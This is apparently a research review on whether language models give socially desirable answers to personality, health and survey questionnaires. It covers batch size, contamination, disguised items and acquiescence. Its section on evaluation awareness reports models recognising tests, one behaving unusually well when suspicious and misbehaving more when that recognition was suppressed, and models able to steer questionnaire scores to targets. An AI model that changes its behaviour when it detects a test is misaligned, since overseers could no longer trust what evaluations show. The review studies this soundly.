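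The label "Big Five personality survey" might alert a model that someone is assessing it, or it might just make the model's output resemble the survey answers and personality profiles in its training text. O'Malley raises a similar possibility for the health questionnaires, where a full set of items could lead the model to answer in a clinical style without any sense of being evaluated. The label experiment shows that identifying the task is enough to change the answers, but not that being judged plays any part in the change.

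*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the questionnaire fixed and changed the situation around it, with models playing fictional characters or people with mental-health problems. It compared a neutral prompt with a job interview, where the character was told to show its best self, and a confidential counselling session, where it was told to be honest. Big Five answers changed little. Agreement with the neutral condition was about 0.85 in both cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

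On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 71% of the answers that changed in the job interview moved in the healthy direction, as did 88% of those that changed in the counselling session. If the models had been adjusting to an audience as people do, they should have reported more distress in counselling, but they reported less. Answers about depression moved in both directions about equally often. The neutral prompt already used a recognizable questionnaire, so any shift caused by recognizing the test may have been present in all three conditions. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of recognition, but it gives little support to the idea that models adjust their answers to who is asking and why.

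Influence from earlier answers is harder to exclude, and some researchers want it. *SCBO* (2026), a method for running simulated surveys in batches, uses it because one person's answers to related questions are correlated, and *CAPE* (2025) keeps earlier exchanges in view to make personality tests more realistic. Tosato and colleagues found that when models could see the earlier part of the conversation, the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters gave more variable answers and the four larger ones gave more consistent answers. They compared the spread of the answers but not their averages, so the result doesn't show whether earlier answers made later ones more flattering.

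The result from the single labelled item only partly addresses this objection. A single item has no answers before it, so earlier answers can't have caused the shift that the label produced. They could still have contributed to the shift in an unlabelled batch of 20. Shuffling the items doesn't rule this out, because a shuffled batch has earlier answers too.

A better test would compare answers by their position in the batch. The model sees all 20 items before it writes anything, so if the shift comes from recognizing the test, the first answer should be about as flattering as the last. If each flattering answer encourages the next, the answers should become more flattering as the batch goes on. Salecha and colleagues have posted their full conversations online, so anyone could check this without running a model.

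A third possibility is that a model has little basis for answering an isolated item and so answers near the middle of the scale. In their paper on *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report that two-thirds of the models they tested favoured the middle option on five-point scales. GPT-4's single-item neuroticism score of 2.87 is also close to the midpoint of 3. Extra items may move a model's answers away from the middle and towards its real leanings, which training has made agreeable and calm. Its scores would then shift in the same direction as if it were trying to look good.

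The health data count against the idea that showing models the whole questionnaire generally strengthens their existing leanings. When the models saw one anxiety item at a time, their answers averaged between 1.9 and 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, on the anxious side of the 1.5 midpoint. When they saw the whole questionnaire, the averages were between 1.1 and 1.4, on the calm side. Strengthening the existing leaning would have made the models look more anxious.

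O'Malley considers a different explanation, that a mixture of items pulls answers towards the middle, and this fails as well. Depression answers started at 1.5 to 1.9 and ended at 0.6 to 1.2, further from the midpoint than before for all four models. (The argument that O'Malley gives against midpoint answering is weaker. It places o1's single-item alcohol answers well above the midpoint, but a total of 12 out of 40 is below it.)

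Seeing the full questionnaire might instead help a model imitate a plausible person. In 14 of the 16 health comparisons, the score moved clearly closer to the published human average when the model saw all the items. GPT-4o mini's strange result on alcohol partly fits this explanation, since its score rose towards the human average and then overshot. But GPT-4's personality scores did the opposite, starting roughly average and ending more than a standard deviation away.

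In both sets of experiments, the answers moved in the socially approved direction, whether that took them closer to the human average or further from it, and whether or not they had to cross the midpoint. Social desirability bias therefore describes the overall pattern well, with alcohol as the exception. The causes could still differ between a model describing itself and a model inventing a member of the public.

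### Whether the single-item score is closer to the truth

The experiments measure only the difference between single-item scores and large-batch scores, so they can't show which is more accurate. Salecha and colleagues describe the large-batch scores as skewed, which makes the single-item score the standard of comparison. A single item does give the model less chance to recognize the test, and no earlier answers to stay consistent with. If GPT-4's neuroticism is really 2.9, its answers understate it by about 0.85 points when it is given 20 items. If it is really 2.0, the 20-item score is correct and the single-item score is too high. The second possibility is plausible for an assistant that its developers trained to be even-tempered.

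Comparing single-item prompts with the anonymous testing of people that Paulhus used can be misleading. Anonymous respondents see the same questionnaire but have less reason to look good, which is a reason to trust their answers more. A model shown only one item doesn't see most of the questionnaire, and it isn't told in the prompt that its answers are private.

Asking items one at a time doesn't produce especially accurate answers when there is something to check them against. O'Malley's models were supposed to answer as random members of the public, but with single items all four came out as moderately to severely anxious and depressed. O'Malley rightly treats the human averages as a rough guide, since they come from particular samples and the prompts gave no age, sex or nationality. The averages are also based on self-reports, which presumably contain some social desirability bias. Even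 so, an anxiety score of 13 or more doesn't describe an ordinary person well when the published averages are around 3.

Kreutner and colleagues had a better standard of comparison, the answers of 7,530 real participants in an American election survey. They asked ten open models to answer as these participants, rating how warmly they felt towards various groups from 0 to 100. The models saw the 16 questions one at a time in fresh contexts, one after another in a single conversation, or all together. The researchers then compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the real answers within groups defined by gender, race and ideology. Asking each question in a fresh context gave the worst match for eight of the ten models. For Llama 3.3, the largest, showing all the questions together improved the match by about 8%. The three methods predicted individual participants' answers about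 equally well.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) also compared single items with a complete questionnaire, a 60-item Big Five inventory that models answered on behalf of 125 Facebook users. The better format depended on the model and the trait. They report the size of the errors but not their direction, so we can't tell whether the full questionnaire produced more flattering profiles.

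Single items may also be less informative because they give the model fewer clues to what they are about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that when items contained fewer explicit cues to the trait in question, models answered items about the same trait less consistently. The cues may have been creating a false consistency, or the models may often have failed to recognize what the question was about without them. Both explanations could apply to an item taken out of its questionnaire.

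None of this establishes that the larger batch gives the true score. The human comparisons concern models playing other people, and answers that imitate a survey respondent well may describe the model itself badly. It is reasonable to treat the single-item score as a different baseline with its own distortions. If GPT-4 has a stable level of neuroticism, at least one of 2.87 and 2.02 misstates it, but the batch-size experiment doesn't show which, or that GPT-4 lied.

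For better control, O'Malley suggests mixing the items with neutral filler so that every prompt has the same length, or stating the purpose in one version of a prompt and hiding it in another. A more direct approach would be to edit the model itself to change how likely it is to recognise the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this and found that the effect on models' behaviour varied from task to task. With a questionnaire, this technique could leave the prompt unchanged. Either approach would isolate the effect of recognition, but finding out which answer is true would still require an independent measure of the trait.

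### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the batch-size experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. O'Malley's study came out in November 2026, but the newest model it tested, o1, dates from December 2024. O'Malley asks for replications on current models and on models from other companies before anyone draws general conclusions.

Researchers have run related comparisons on newer models to study other questions. Kreutner and colleagues compared single items with whole surveys on models that included Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025, but they asked about feelings towards social groups. Tosato and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to the same two model families, with and without showing them their earlier answers, and reported only how much the answers varied. Okada and colleagues measured socially desirable responding by changing the instructions, not the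 number of items.

Recent models still produce flattering profiles. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for openness (human average 3.98), 4.69 for conscientiousness (3.55), 4.27 for agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 for neuroticism (3.04) over 20 runs of a Big Five inventory. But it scored 3.10 on extraversion, slightly below the human 3.18. GPT-4's extraversion had risen along with its other socially desirable traits as the batches grew, so the same bias should have raised GPT-5's too. Without single-item scores for GPT-5, it is unclear whether the bias has weakened, whether it now affects only some traits, or whether GPT-5 would have scored even lower on extraversion without it.

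## Whether models know the questionnaires, and what disguising the items does

The standard questionnaires are easy to find online, often with their scoring keys. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes them, along with papers about how people answer them. AI researchers call it contamination when test material gets into a model's training data. On an exam, contamination lets a model repeat answers from that data. A personality questionnaire has no correct answers, but a model that can identify what an item measures could answer on that basis, whether or not the answer is true of the model.

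### What models remember

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires: the BFI-44 (a 44-item Big Five inventory), the PVQ-40 (which covers ten basic values, such as benevolence and power), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad. Each model did five tasks.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Point of comparison |
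|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the real item, where 1 is identical) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing key word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | None |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, an accuracy score up to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the BFI-44 |
| Give the points each answer option earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 to 1.94 for guessing |
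| Pick the answer that produces a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 for guessing |

Most models reproduce the items rather poorly. A model could match the average similarity of 0.31 by writing a general definition of the trait, without having been trained on the questionnaire. GPT-5 is an exception, as it scored 0.67 on the BFI-44 and filled in 84% of the missing words.

The missing-word task probably overstates how well models remember the PVQ-40, because each item has two sentences that make much the same point. An item about wanting to be rich also mentions money and expensive things, so a reader who had never seen it could guess the word "rich". This may be why models filled in 57% of the words on the PVQ-40 but 31% to 35% on the other three questionnaires.

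A model can name the trait an item measures without having memorized the questionnaire. Anyone who knows what neuroticism is can see that "worries a lot" measures it. Han and colleagues count this task as a kind of memorization, but a near-perfect score may just mean that the items are easy to understand. The difference hardly matters for interpreting a model's answers, since the model can identify what the item is about either way.

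Some models also know the scoring rules, including which items to reverse. Llama 3.1 405B was an exception, with an average error of 2.25 points on the BFI-44, worse than the 1.60 expected from guessing. Scoring every item backwards would give an error of 2.4, so the model may have read the scale the wrong way round.

### Answering to reach a target

The last task is the most relevant to faking. Han and colleagues gave each model an item, the trait it measures, the answer options and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest point on the scale), and asked for the answer that would produce that score. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average across the four questionnaires, and it hit every target on the BFI-44.

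To look agreeable, a respondent needs to work out that disagreeing with an item like "tends to find fault with others" raises its agreeableness score, which it can do without having seen the item before. A model that can do this for every item can pass for a truly agreeable respondent, even on a questionnaire with balanced keys. Memorizing the wording adds little, since a model could recite all 44 items and still be unable to identify which answers look good.

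The prompt helped the model by naming the trait, reminding it to reverse the score where necessary, and giving it a score to aim for. The results therefore show that many models can steer their scores, but not that they do so without being asked.

Knowing the scoring rules was a separate skill from using them to reach a target score. On the BFI-44, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the correct points to every option but missed its target scores by 0.46 points on average. Qwen3-235B hit every target, even though it was off by 0.86 points when it assigned points to the options.

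### The same items in disguise

If models use an item's wording to work out what it measures, making the trait less obvious should change their answers. Ordinary rewording, like that of Salecha and colleagues, isn't enough to test this because the new items are still recognizably about the same traits.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, which shares several authors with the contamination study, rewrites all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40, replacing words that name a trait or value with descriptions of concrete behaviour. It keeps the answer scales and the keying. The personality items complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", and the values items describe a person for the respondent to compare itself with.

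| Original item | Target | Disguised item |
|---|---|---|
| "is talkative" | Extraversion | "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say" |
| "has a forgiving nature" | Agreeableness | "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly" |
| "tends to be lazy" | Conscientiousness (reverse-keyed) | "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear" |
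| "They like surprises" (first sentence) | Stimulation, a value | "They would rather open an unmarked envelope than be told what is inside" |

Eight open models answered both versions. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of variance in its item scores that was explained by the trait or value each item targeted. If a model scored 5 on every agreeableness item, 1 on every neuroticism item and so on, the share would be 1. Random answers would also produce a small share, about 0.09 on the personality items and 0.23 on the values items, because each trait or value has only a limited number of items.

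| Average of eight models | Personality, original | Personality, disguised | Values, original | Values, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the target when asked (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Share of score variance explained by the target | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| Agreement with the study's other measure | 0.264 | 0.462 | 0.312 | 0.421 |

Disguising the personality items lowered the share explained by the target in all eight models (p = .004). In four models, chance could easily produce the share found with the disguised items, while this was true of only one model with the original items. On the values items, the share fell in five models and rose in three, and the average drop could be chance (p = .078). But the values items weren't disguised very well, since recognition of the target fell only from 0.70 to 0.63.

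The study's other measure uses replies to real people's requests for help or advice. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each of a set of prewritten replies, which human ratings had already linked to particular values and traits. Disguising the items brought the models' questionnaire profiles closer to these results, as one would expect if obvious wording had been shifting the questionnaire answers away from how the models usually reply. The agreement is still modest, and for personality it depends on how each model ranks only five traits, so a small change in the ranking can change the agreement a lot.

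The disguise hid what each item measured, but the models still saw statements and a rating scale, so they may have recognized the questionnaire as easily as before. The batch-size experiments, by contrast, kept the items' wording the same and made the test more obvious.

The results also don't show directly whether the answers became less flattering. A model that always gave approved answers would score high on four traits and low on neuroticism, and the target would explain a lot of the variance. A fall in the share of variance the target explains is consistent with less flattery, but anything else that made the answers less consistent would also lower it. Average trait scores on the disguised items would be better evidence, but the researchers report only how the answers cluster.

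### Before and after instruction tuning

The same researchers compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models don't reliably answer a question with a number, so for both versions they used the probability the model gave each numbered option. The table shows the share of variance explained by the target.

| Items | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
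| Values, original | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| Values, disguised | 0.453 | 0.447 |
| Personality, original | 0.379 | 0.361 |
| Personality, disguised | 0.192 | 0.163 |

On the original values items, the share rose after tuning in all four pairs. On the disguised items, it rose slightly in two pairs and fell in the other two, so on average it hardly changed. In every pair, tuning had a more positive effect on the original items than on the disguised ones. The p-value for this difference is .0625, the lowest that four pairs can give. With two possible directions for each pair, there are 16 possible patterns, and only one has all four differences in the predicted direction. More pairs could provide much stronger evidence.

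One interpretation is that tuning teaches models to endorse approved values when they can see which value an item is about. Tuning also raised scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. These results fit social desirability bias well, but they would also fit a model that had really become more benevolent and showed it only when the question was clear.

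The personality results don't fit this pattern. Tuning changed them little on average, and the disguise cut the share by about half in both base and tuned models. If the obvious wording of personality items affects the answers, it apparently does so before developers train the model to be an assistant.

### Knowing, recognising and acting

A model may know a questionnaire item or what it measures, recognise that someone is testing it, and change its answer as a result. The evidence suggests that each of these often happens without the next.

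In the disguise study, the target of an item on the original BFI-44 tended to explain less of the variance in the answers of models that were better at recognising it. The rank correlation across the seven models was about −0.75. If recognising the target were enough to make answers vary mainly with it, the correlation should be positive. GPT-OSS-120B recognised targets best, with an F1 of 0.98, but the target explained only 15% of the variance in its answers. Gemma 3 4B recognised them worst, with an F1 of 0.67, and had the highest share of variance explained, 79%.

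A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separates test prompts from ordinary users' messages. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt looks more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best layer in every model scored above 0.7, a moderate result.

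On prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's written responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal signal for a given prompt predicted whether the response would contain such a sign little better than a random direction in the network did. So a model's failure to mention that a questionnaire is a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed.

Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran several kinds of experiment on 37 open models to examine how well they detected tests, how much their behaviour changed and what their internal activity showed. Only one of the 15 correlations between the results was statistically significant.

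In one experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different introductions. On average, they complied with 18.0% of the requests when there was no introduction, 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Models that behaved well only when graded should have complied more often when told the situation was real than when told about a grader. Perhaps both introductions made the request seem more serious.

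Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also found no sign that recognition mattered. The study trained two small open models on harmful medical or financial advice and measured how their behaviour changed. Their behaviour changed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, although Kaplan could not rule out some effect of recognition.

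Other experiments did find an effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values bias their answers. By default, most of the models showed little or no sign of suspecting a test. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the models showed more signs of recognizing one, and the bias fell sharply in almost every model. Salecha and colleagues got a similar result by telling GPT-4 that a single item came from a personality survey.

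Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in September 2025 that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of cases and tended to behave unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising fake or suspicious situations, the model voiced suspicion less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic thought that recognising a test might make the model's ethical principles more prominent, without the model trying to fool the evaluator. If something similar happens with questionnaires, answers could shift towards approved options without deliberate impression management.

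Whether recognising a questionnaire changes a model's answers seems to depend on the model and the task, so researchers have to check this for each questionnaire. They can't do so by giving the questionnaire only in its usual form. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves more generally that test scores alone cannot identify the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

### How well current models recognise tests

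The best models are now fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how well the models would recognise tests unprompted.

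Models released since then may be even better at recognising tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that such recognition limits what its alignment tests can show.

None of these figures come from personality questionnaires, which are probably easier to spot. Nayan and colleagues found that some models detected tests largely by their format. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508, close to guessing, when test-like formatting was no longer correlated with actual tests. Questionnaires have a distinctive format, and even GPT-4 could usually name the source from five items. It seems safe to assume that a current frontier model recognises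 a complete, undisguised personality questionnaire, but that doesn't show that it answers differently as a result.

### What a disguised item can show

If removing a cue changes a score, the score depended on that cue, provided that nothing else changed. Rewriting an item usually changes something else too. For example, one reverse-keyed neuroticism item, "remains calm in tense situations", became "was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off". A calm person who followed someone else's directions would agree with the first and reject the second. The new item partly measures leadership and asks about an event that many calm people have never experienced.

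Many of the new items also describe things a language model can't do. A model might be said to worry, in a loose sense, but it doesn't do laundry or lie awake at night. If it answered literally and gave every such item a 1, it would score 1 for conscientiousness on the item about booking flights in January and being at the gate in June, and 5, after reversal, on the item about leaving the laundry. Scores within the same trait would scatter, and the share of variance explained by the target would fall, even if social desirability bias had played no part in the original answers. This could account for some of the drop on the personality items, 16 of which are reverse-keyed.

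In base models, disguising the values items did not reduce the share explained by the target (0.417 before, 0.453 after). The rewritten items evidently still conveyed the values, so the rewriting is less likely to explain the drop from 0.613 to 0.447 in the tuned models. On the personality items, the share fell by half even in base models. Either these models already depended on the obvious wording, or the new items measure something different.

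Rankings of values from the disguised and original questionnaires correlated at 0.72, about the same as the 0.74 between the standard long and short questionnaires in the same models. For personality traits, the correlation was 0.65, somewhat below the 0.77 between the long and short questionnaires.

Human respondents could provide better evidence. If people answered the original and disguised items the same way, and both sets of answers agreed with ratings from people who knew them, a shift that appeared only in models would be hard to attribute to a change in meaning. The researchers checked their disguises with language models and a program that compares the meanings of sentences, but not with people. Even with validated rewrites, an unchanged score would be somewhat ambiguous, because the models could still recognise what many disguised items measured and might have been responding to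 that in both versions.

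## Experiments on how the items are worded

Researchers can also change an item without hiding the trait it measures, by reversing its meaning, adding a "not", swapping the answer options or asking about somebody else. These changes mostly test for acquiescence and other directional response biases, though some also affect how flattering the answers are.

In 2023, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reported that language models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, a longer version of that work, measured how strong the tendency was. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items, and subtracted the average for those items from the average for the forward-keyed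 ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0 on this "agree bias", and one who answers 5 to everything gets 4. (It is twice the bias estimate in the measurement model described earlier.)

The average agree bias among 1,015,342 people was close to 0. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The other two models reached 1.5.

The measure pools all five traits, but most of IPIP's openness items are forward-keyed and most of its emotional stability items are reverse-keyed. Under those keys, a respondent who scores 5 on openness, 3 on emotional stability and 4 on everything else would get an agree bias of 0.4 without any tendency to agree. Uneven trait scores might therefore explain much of GPT-4's 0.6, but no combination of them could produce a bias of 1.5.

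### Reversing every item

Acquiescence could also have produced some of the shift that Salecha and colleagues found when they showed models more items at once. If GPT-4 agrees more readily when it is shown more items, its scores will rise on any trait with mostly forward-keyed items. To test this, Salecha and colleagues made one version of their questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items, which they wrote using negations. They compared GPT-4's scores when it was shown one item at a time with its scores when it was shown 20.

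| Version | Average shift (points) | Average shift (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| All items forward-keyed | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| All items reverse-keyed | 0.37 | 0.54 |

When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, the bias shrank but kept its direction. Acquiescence alone would have reversed it, making GPT-4 look less agreeable and less conscientious in larger batches. They concluded that acquiescence could not account for all of the bias.

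It is tempting to go further and split the shift into two parts. Let D be the part that comes from social desirability and A the part that comes from increased agreement. If the two simply add,

D + A = 1.15 (all items forward-keyed)
D − A = 0.54 (all items reverse-keyed)

D is then the midpoint of the two figures, about 0.85, and A is about 0.3. (On neuroticism, agreement and desirability push answers to forward-keyed items in opposite directions. Allowing for this increases A but doesn't change D.) On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, A cancels out and the shift should be about 0.85.

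The standard questionnaire gave 1.22. Under the additive assumption, any mixture of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items must fall between 0.54 and 1.15. The excess over 1.15 is small and may be chance. But if the standard questionnaire has a reasonable balance of keys, it should give about 0.85, and the excess over that is harder to attribute to chance. Its reverse-keyed items seem to have behaved much like forward-keyed ones, while the newly written reversals did not. So the rewriting must have changed something besides the key.

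Negation is the obvious possible explanation for the smaller shift. Many of IPIP's own reverse-keyed items, such as "Insult people", describe bad behaviour without a "not". If GPT-4 sometimes overlooked the negations in the new items, its answers to those items would have moved the wrong way and cancelled part of the shift. Overlooking them on about 28% of items would be enough to reduce 1.22 to 0.54 without any acquiescence. Milder confusion that moved answers towards the middle of the scale could have the same effect. Salecha and colleagues similarly suggest that reversed items may occupy a different region of meaning for the model. But negation may not matter this much on every questionnaire, since Meyer and colleagues found that leaving out negated items hardly changed their correlations.

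These figures are all shifts between batch sizes, so a tendency to agree that was equally strong with one item and with 20 would cancel out. The smaller shift on reversed items could also mean that GPT-4's answers to them were already more flattering when it saw one item at a time. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a fully reversed questionnaire would be more accurate.

### Whether models favour the word "no"

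Braun looked for acquiescence in questions that had correct answers. The 7,595 questions came from nine tasks, seven in English and one each in German and Polish. Most concerned contracts, for example whether a clause limits a party's liability, though the largest English task was deciding whether a sentence contains a definition. Braun phrased every question in five ways:

- a neutral choice, such as "Cap" or "Uncapped"
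- a plain yes/no question about the first option
- "Do you agree that...?"
- "Don't you agree that...?"
- "Do you disagree that...?"

Out of 3,394 English questions, the table shows how often each model chose the second option (B) in the neutral version and how often it answered "no" in three of the others. "No" is option B in the yes/no and "agree" versions, but option A in the "disagree" version.

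| Model | Neutral: B | Yes/no: "no" | Agree: "no" | Disagree: "no" | "No" as a share of agree and disagree answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

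With the plain yes/no question, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 190% more often than it had chosen B, and GPT-4o 70% more often. Braun also reports increases of 190% and 17% for the "disagree" version, where Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the five models to show a fall (83%). Braun concludes that, in English, models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The "disagree" figures don't support this. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of B answers in the neutral version, although "no" to a "disagree" question means A. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 2,915 times in the neutral version. If it had been perfectly consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,915 times in the "disagree" version, and Braun would have counted this as an increase of about 509%. It answered "no" 1,390 times. All five models answered "no" in the "disagree" version less often than they chose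 A in the neutral version.

The last column of the table, calculated from Braun's counts, gives a better test. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A consistent respondent answers "no" to exactly one of them, so "no" should make up half of the answers. Four of the models answered "no" well below half of the time, so they leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o was almost exactly balanced. The earlier observation that four of the five models preferred "no" even when it meant agreement is therefore an artefact of the comparison.

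All five models rejected the first option more often when a neutral choice was reworded as a yes/no question. For Llama 3.1 8B, some of this shift towards "no" corrected its overuse of "Cap" in the neutral version of the liability task. It had answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although only half contained a cap. The yes/no wording raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%.

The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. With the plain yes/no question, GPT-4o's "no" answers fell by 24% in German and rose by 21% in Polish. Each language had only one task, so differences between the tasks could explain why the results differed.

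*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a small and mixed effect with opinion questions from an American survey. The researchers rewrote 176 questions to suggest one answer, usually by adding a phrase such as "wouldn't you agree". Six of the nine models then agreed significantly more often, Llama 2 13B agreed less often, and two showed no significant change. But typing errors and scrambled letters, which hardly affect people's answers, also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers shifted by 5.5 points on average when the question invited agreement and by 11.7 in the other direction when it contained random typos.

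Braun objects that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, because a "no" might mean either "no, I wouldn't" or "no, you're right". The phrase can also invite a "yes". All five of Braun's models answered "yes" to "Don't you agree?" more often than to "Do you agree?". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) examined replies to "Do you not agree with what X did?" and found that both "yes" and "no" were sometimes followed by approval of X and sometimes by disapproval. We may therefore learn little about a model's judgement from a one-word answer to such a question.

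Braun warns that results from legal documents may not generalize, so even a clear result might not apply to self-description. When a model judges whether a contract clause limits liability, it can check the text, and neither answer makes it look good. An item such as "I sympathize with others" has a plainly more flattering answer, and the prompt contains no text to check it against. Likert items also usually ask for a number, so a preference for the word "no" would not affect the answer, although a model could prefer certain numbers. Sühr and colleagues also tested older models than Braun did, so any difference between their results could come from the models or the task.

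### Rewording questions for simulated people

Researchers can also reword questions specifically to reduce social desirability bias. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried this on models standing in for human survey respondents, a method called silicon sampling. They gave each model 5,441 invented profiles, with details such as age, race and political party, and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They could then compare the simulated answers with those of real respondents.

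For the nine questions with a socially approved side, the desirability gap is how much further the simulated answers lean towards that side than the real ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average gap was positive for all three models: 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

Chapala and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt. First, they rewrote the questions in the third person, so that "do you favor" became "how would this respondent assess", and made some questions more neutral. Second, they reversed the meaning of six questions. Third, they added an instruction to value logic and objectivity. Fourth, they added a preamble promising that nobody would judge the answers. In a further analysis, they used the third person without the other edits.

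The table shows how each change affected the average absolute gap between the simulated and real answers. Negative numbers mean the gap shrank. An asterisk marks effects that were reliable across questions.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person with other edits | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reversed meaning | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
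| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Promise of no judgement | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person wording worked best, reducing the gap for two of the models by roughly a fifth, and the other edits added little. The larger Llama model didn't benefit on average, partly because its errors went in both directions. For instance, it chose the approved answer on gay marriage less often than real respondents did, so there was no excess of approved answers to remove on that question.

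Promising GPT-4.1 mini that it wouldn't be judged made its answers more socially desirable, although researchers use this promise to make people more candid. Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may draw attention to the evaluation, but they didn't test this.

Reversing the questions failed here, although it halved the shift in the experiment by Salecha and colleagues. The reversed questions were often not exact opposites of the originals. One question asked about a couple in which the man works and the woman looks after the home. The reversed version asked about a couple who share both kinds of work, and a person could easily approve of both arrangements. All three models did much worse on this question when it was reversed. As Chapala and colleagues acknowledge, the reversed version arguably measures a different attitude.

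A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better simulation. The full rewrite made GPT-4.1 mini less likely to choose the approved answer on income inequality, but it also moved the model's overall distribution of answers further from that of real respondents. The approved answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a smaller gap may partly reflect a change in the simulated respondents' politics. In the 2024 edition of the survey and in three European countries, rewording helped on some questions but not others.

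### What each change can isolate

Reversing a question's meaning is the only one of these changes that distinguishes a preference for an answer from a preference for a word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested this with 16 models that had to judge whether using a software tool was wise. All of them seemed reluctant to use it under the standard wording, and five rephrasings that kept "yes" and "no" in the same roles barely changed this result. But when three other wordings reversed the roles, four models (three versions of Qwen3.5 and GLM-4 32B) switched from reluctant to willing every time, which showed that their apparent caution had been a preference for "no". Seven models gave the same verdict under all three reversals. Paraphrasing alone would have missed this difference, and paraphrasing questionnaire items without reversing their keys has the same limitation.

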